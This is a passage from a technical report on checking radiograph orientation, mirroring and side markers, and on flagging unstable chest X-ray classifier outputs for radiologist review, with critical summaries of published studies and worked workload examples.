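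| Ring filters | Exact under flips with symmetric shrinking; approximate at most other angles | Retraining; filters can't register direction | Images without an orientation, if accuracy on stored images holds |
| Blur before shrinking | None, but less sensitivity to small shifts | Retraining; little extra computation | Any, if fine detail survives |
| Image-dependent shrinking | Exact for shifts that wrap around | Retraining | Any, with a separate test at the borders |
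| Penalty on scores | None | Extra runs during training | Any, for transformations that preserve the label |
| Penalty on saliency maps | None, for the scores or for faithfulness | About twice the training time in Jiao and colleagues' test | Experimental for medical images |

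## Checking orientation and flagging unstable cases in use

A hospital that can't retrain its classifier can still control which images the classifier receives and which of its answers a person checks. Software should first check an image's orientation, then correct or reject the image, run the classifier, and finally flag doubtful answers.

### Turned and incomplete images

In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise a chest radiograph's projection (back to front, front to back or from the side) and rotation (upright, upside down, or a quarter turn to the left or right). They developed it on about 376,000 images from two public collections and tested it on 87,510 from another institution. The AUROC was 1.00 for every projection and rotation.

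Even with that AUROC, the network got the projection wrong on 1.5% of the test images. Radiologists found that the image header, the information stored with the picture, listed the wrong projection for 3.3% of them. Suppose a hospital with the same error rates checks 100,000 radiographs and raises an alarm whenever the network and header disagree. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 3,250 alarms will be correct and 1,450 false. The false alarms will tend to involve patients with large hearts, which the network sometimes took as a sign of a front-to-back image, or curved spines, which it sometimes took as a sign of a side view.

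The network has no class for mirrored images, so it can't detect a left-right reversal. It labels a mirrored chest image "upright" if the head is at the top. The "upside down" class includes both images rotated by 180 degrees and images flipped top to bottom. Rotating the image by 180 degrees corrects the first kind but leaves the second mirrored, so a mirror check has to follow the rotation check.

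Mitsuyama and colleagues' second network recognises body parts and separates complete chest images from those that cut off part of a lung. This check can stop an image whose missing strip might contain a small pneumothorax. Its accuracy for incomplete chests was 99.8% at an outside hospital, but only 655 of the 91,490 images there were incomplete, so a network that never labelled an image incomplete would have reached 99.3%. The AUROC of 0.99 is better evidence that the network can detect incomplete chests.

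### Mirrored images

Software that detects mirroring needs mirrored training images. If it must also detect quarter turns, it needs eight classes, one for each of the four rotations with and without a mirror flip. ReachMD's *AI in Radiologic Imaging* (2025) describes a system that detects both projection and left-right reversal, but it gives no accuracy figures and identifies the study on reversal only by its publisher, so a hospital can't use it to choose a product.

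The network that Lee and colleagues trained is a better guide to what is possible. It was right on 97.9% of images in a set where half were mirrored. Far fewer files are mirrored in a hospital. If one file in 1,000 were mirrored and the network were equally accurate on both kinds, then in a million radiographs it would flag about 979 mirrored files correctly and about 21,000 normal ones by mistake. Software that automatically flipped every flagged image would reverse about 21 correct images for each one it repaired. A stricter threshold for flagging would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the mirrored files.

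### Reading the side marker

The side marker, a lead letter, is a second source of evidence. Filice and Frantz (2019), in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, trained a network to sort radiographs of nine limb and joint regions into "left", "right" and "unknown". Their practice took about 500,000 radiographs a year, and up to half lacked a properly recorded side in the header. Among the 4,619 examinations they collected, 15% had no recorded side, and 23 included images whose header did not match the marker.

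The network reached an AUROC of 0.999 for telling left from right. It chose the wrong side for 20 of 2,776 test images with a readable marker. Another 46 images had no readable marker, and it assigned a side to eight of them. The AUROC doesn't reflect those eight because it compares only left and right. All eight had confidence scores below 83%, so a cut-off at that level would have excluded them.

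To correct old records, Filice and Frantz added a second network that draws boxes around the letters and handles images the first network is unsure about. If an examination's images still gave no majority, the system left the record unchanged. It assigned 99 of 100 examinations correctly and left the other unchanged. They call this arguably better than radiographers, who mislabelled 7 of 1,483 examinations. However, with no errors in 100 examinations, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, well above the radiographers' 0.5%.

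The study also treated the lead letter as correct, so accurately reading a wrongly placed letter counted as a success. On a chest radiograph, which shows both sides, the software has to identify the letter and also record where it lies and whether it is reversed. Filice and Frantz mention chest images only as a possible extension.

### Comparing marker, header and anatomy

Establishing the orientation requires both the marker and the anatomy. In a frontal chest image shown in the usual way, an L marker belongs on the viewer's right, and the tip of the heart normally points to that side. The table covers the main combinations.

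| Side marker | Tip of the heart | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible, in its usual place | Viewer's right | Usual layout, or reversed organs with two errors that cancel out | Run the classifier |
| Reversed, on the opposite side | Viewer's left | Mirrored file of an ordinary patient | Radiographer confirms; the classifier reads a corrected copy |
| Legible, in its usual place | Viewer's left | Dextrocardia, a displaced heart, or a digital letter added after a flip | Radiologist compares earlier images |
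| Reversed, on the opposite side | Viewer's right | Mirrored file of a patient with reversed organs | Radiologist compares earlier images |
| Legible, on the opposite side | Viewer's right | Misplaced letter, or a mirrored file of a patient with reversed organs | Radiographer checks the marker; radiologist compares earlier images |
| Missing | Viewer's left | Any of these | Hold the image until someone has checked it |

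A third clue is whether the projection matches the header. A mismatch makes an accidental flip more likely, because the recorded beam direction determines whether the image is mirrored. A reversed lead letter is stronger evidence, but only about one radiograph in five had a lead letter in the Adelaide audit by Chung and colleagues.

Silent correction is dangerous for the few patients whose hearts lie on the right. If a patient with situs inversus has a collapsed right lung and software flips the radiograph into the usual layout, the collapsed lung appears on the left and the heart looks normal, so nobody has a reason to suspect the image. A doctor could then put the drain into the healthy side. If one file in 1,000 is mirrored, filing errors account for more mirrored-looking chests than rare anatomy does. Automatic correction still isn't justified when a radiographer can settle the question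 by checking the patient.

Quarter turns are safer to correct automatically, because no patient's chest is turned sideways relative to the head. The software should still keep the original file and visibly mark the corrected copy.

Some software mirrors images only to standardize the classifier's input. *AI-Assisted Detection of Supraspinatus Tendon Pathologies Using a Hierarchical Deep Learning Model* describes a shoulder MRI system that predicts the side from the image, because the headers were incomplete or inconsistent across hospitals. It then flips every shoulder it predicts to be left, 406 of 1,192 cases, so that all inputs look like right shoulders. This is reasonable as long as the archive keeps the original image and the true side. Any heatmap of a flipped image has to be flipped back before a doctor looks at it.

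### Sensitivity to rotation as a warning

Once the orientation is settled, the software can look for images on which the classifier may be unreliable. Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, measure how far rotation moves an image's embedding, the list of numbers into which a network converts the image. Their network, RAD-DINO, learned from chest radiographs without diagnostic labels and produces 768 numbers per image. With $e(x)$ for the embedding and $R_\theta$ for a rotation by $\theta$ degrees, the risk score is

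$$s(x)=\sum_{\theta\in\{-30,-15,15,30\}}\lVert e(R_\theta x)-e(x)\rVert$$

where the bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance. The score needs no diagnosis, so a hospital can compute it for every new image.

Shu and colleagues set cut-offs for the score using one set of patients, then applied them to divide 42,918 radiographs from other patients into four groups of similar size. They tested three classifiers on four findings. Sensitivity was 20 to 30 percentage points lower in the least stable group than in the more stable ones, and a gap remained after they matched the groups for how common each disease was. The classifiers' confidence (the larger of $p$ and $1-p$) was highest in the least stable group. They conclude that the score can be used to find overconfident errors that would be missed using confidence alone.

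The results for pleural effusion with the RAD-DINO classifier suggest another explanation:

| Measure | Most stable group | Least stable group |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, with disease frequency matched | 0.805 | 0.925 |
| Average confidence, all images | 0.770 | 0.906 |
| Average confidence, images with effusion | 0.790 | 0.781 |
| Average confidence, images without effusion | 0.760 | 0.915 |
| Average age, all images in the group | 64.8 years | 53.9 years |

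The classifier ranked patients much better in the least stable group. Its extra confidence came from images without an effusion, for which a low score is correct. The patients were also 11 years younger on average. The lower sensitivity may therefore be because the single threshold of 0.5 is too high for this group. If so, a lower threshold would help more than a warning on each image. If the confidences were accurate, the classifier would be wrong on only about 9% of the least stable images and 23% of the most stable ones.

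Rotations of 15 and 30 degrees are also larger than most patients' tilt. Two of the three classifiers don't use the RAD-DINO embedding, so for them the score measures the instability of a different network. Shu and colleagues didn't test whether the score finds errors better than confidence or test-time augmentation does.

They suggest accepting the two more stable groups automatically and sending the least stable one to a clinician, which would mean reviewing about a quarter of all images. Accepting the other two groups automatically is unsafe, because the RAD-DINO classifier missed 22% of pneumothoraces in the second most stable group.

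### Three error detectors at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues compared warning signals. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, and tested both on 25,554 radiographs from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each combination of radiograph and finding counts as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of positive decisions were wrong, depending on the model and site.

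The first signal is the decision margin, the distance in logits between the score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.6 has a margin of 1.25. A small margin suggests an error.

The second is test-time augmentation agreement, measured here as the difference in score between the image and its mirror image. No other transformation was used. Both models had been trained on mirrored chest images, as well as on rotations of up to 14.4 degrees, small shifts and changes of scale.

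The third signal is how strongly the saliency map concentrates on the chest. With $R$ for a region around the lungs and heart,

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's total inside }R}{\text{share of the image that }R\text{ covers}}$$

A map with 80% of its total inside a region covering half the image has a concentration of 1.6, compared with 1 for an evenly spread map.

The table shows how well each signal separated correct from wrong positive decisions, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the change in AUROC from adding saliency to a detector that already combined the other two signals. The combination was fitted on NIH patients.

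| Model and site | Margin | Mirror agreement | Saliency concentration | Change from adding saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
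| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The margin was the best single signal in five of the six rows, but it was only moderately good. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of the DenseNet's positive decisions with the largest margins lowered the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%. Adding saliency raised the detector's AUROC by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals.

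Including map concentration made the DenseNet's detector worse in Hanoi. Among NIH patients, concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for the other signals, so the detector used concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, however, concentrated maps were associated with correct decisions. Much of this reversal probably reflects which findings the model flagged at each site, because within single findings, concentration was close to chance at predicting errors at both sites. The association also reversed with LIME and SHAP, two other explanation methods.

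A plausible saliency map is weak evidence that a positive decision is correct, because image features that strongly but wrongly suggest a finding are usually in the chest too. The DenseNet's median concentration was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong positive decisions.

The margin flagged missed findings better, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.84 for the DenseNet, against 0.63 to 0.72 for mirror agreement. Mirror agreement may partly repeat the margin, because the study measured differences in scores instead of logits, and the same change in logit moves a mid-range score more than an extreme one.

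Saliency helped more with detecting missed findings when the researchers fitted the detector separately at each site, with the largest gain, 0.052, for the transformer at Stanford. Fitting at each site requires local cases with confirmed diagnoses, and Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use those cases to adjust thresholds. At Stanford, with thresholds chosen on NIH images, the DenseNet's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs was 0.8%, down from 42.4%, although its AUROC was still 0.83. A disagreement check would probably miss this failure, because a score far below the threshold stays below it after a small change.

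The study doesn't show whether disagreement under small tilts or shifts would be a better warning, or whether a mirror flip would reveal more in a model trained without flips. It also didn't test the stability of saliency maps as a signal, and averaging the Grad-CAM maps would have hidden any instability.

### The workload from a disagreement threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital runs a pneumothorax classifier on 1,000 radiographs a day, and 60 of its decisions are wrong. The software also scores two copies of each image, one tilted three degrees to the left and the other three degrees to the right, and computes the gap between the highest and lowest of the three logits. A radiologist reviews every image whose gap exceeds a chosen threshold, which takes two minutes per image.

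| Gap in logits | Images to review | Wrong decisions among them | Reviews per error found | Time per day | Errors not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 250 | 30 | 8.3 | 8 h 20 min | 30 |
| Above 1 | 100 | 18 | 5.6 | 3 h 20 min | 42 |
| Above 2 | 20 | 6 | 3.3 | 40 min | 54 |

Reviewing images at random would take about 17 reviews per error, so the gap is informative at all three thresholds. The hospital could instead review the 100 images with the smallest margins. Suppose these include 24 wrong decisions, and that the two lists of 100 share 60 images and 14 errors. Adding the gap list to the margin list would then mean reviewing 40 more images to find only four more errors, or ten reviews per error. Before adding the gap list, the hospital should check how many errors the next 40 images on the margin list contain.

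The more findings a classifier checks, the more images get a warning. If each of 14 findings has a 2% chance of exceeding its threshold, and the chances are independent, about 25% of images get at least one warning. The true share would probably be lower because findings often occur together, but a threshold that seems strict for one finding can still produce more warnings than a department can handle.

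### What to show, record and review

The system should always send an orientation conflict to a person before it shows the classifier's answer. The message should describe the specific conflict, for example "heart on the viewer's left, L marker in its usual place", because a radiographer can't work out what to check from "image quality warning".

A changed answer should trigger review if the transformation is one that patients or equipment really produce, the correct label should have stayed the same, and an error would affect treatment soon. A pneumothorax decision that changes after a three-degree tilt meets all three conditions. A "left effusion" score that drops after a mirror flip fails the second, because the effusion now appears on the right and the correct label has changed. For less urgent findings, the hospital can require a large logit gap as well as a changed decision, so that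 scores near the threshold don't all produce warnings. Agreement between the copies never justifies skipping a reading that would otherwise take place.

Clinicians need to see the original image, any correction made to it, the classifier's decision and the reason for a warning. A warning such as "The answer changed when the image was tilted by three degrees" is more useful than an unexplained reliability score. If the product shows a heatmap, it should also state that a highlighted area in a plausible location doesn't confirm the finding. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists use such maps, so the effect of this wording is unknown.

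The log should hold enough to repeat the decision:

- the original file and every correction, with the name of the person who confirmed it
- the projection and side in the header, and the letter, position and direction of the marker
- the versions of the orientation checker and the classifier, and the threshold in force
- the logits for the original and each transformed copy
- the reviewer's conclusion and, where available, the confirmed diagnosis

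Weekly totals from this log can reveal faults that single cases don't. If orientation alarms rise from 2% to 6% after the hospital replaces a detector, the new equipment is probably sending images with the wrong settings.

A new disagreement warning should first run without appearing on anyone's screen. During that period, radiologists review a random sample of the images it flags and another of those it doesn't. The second sample is needed to estimate how many errors the warning misses.
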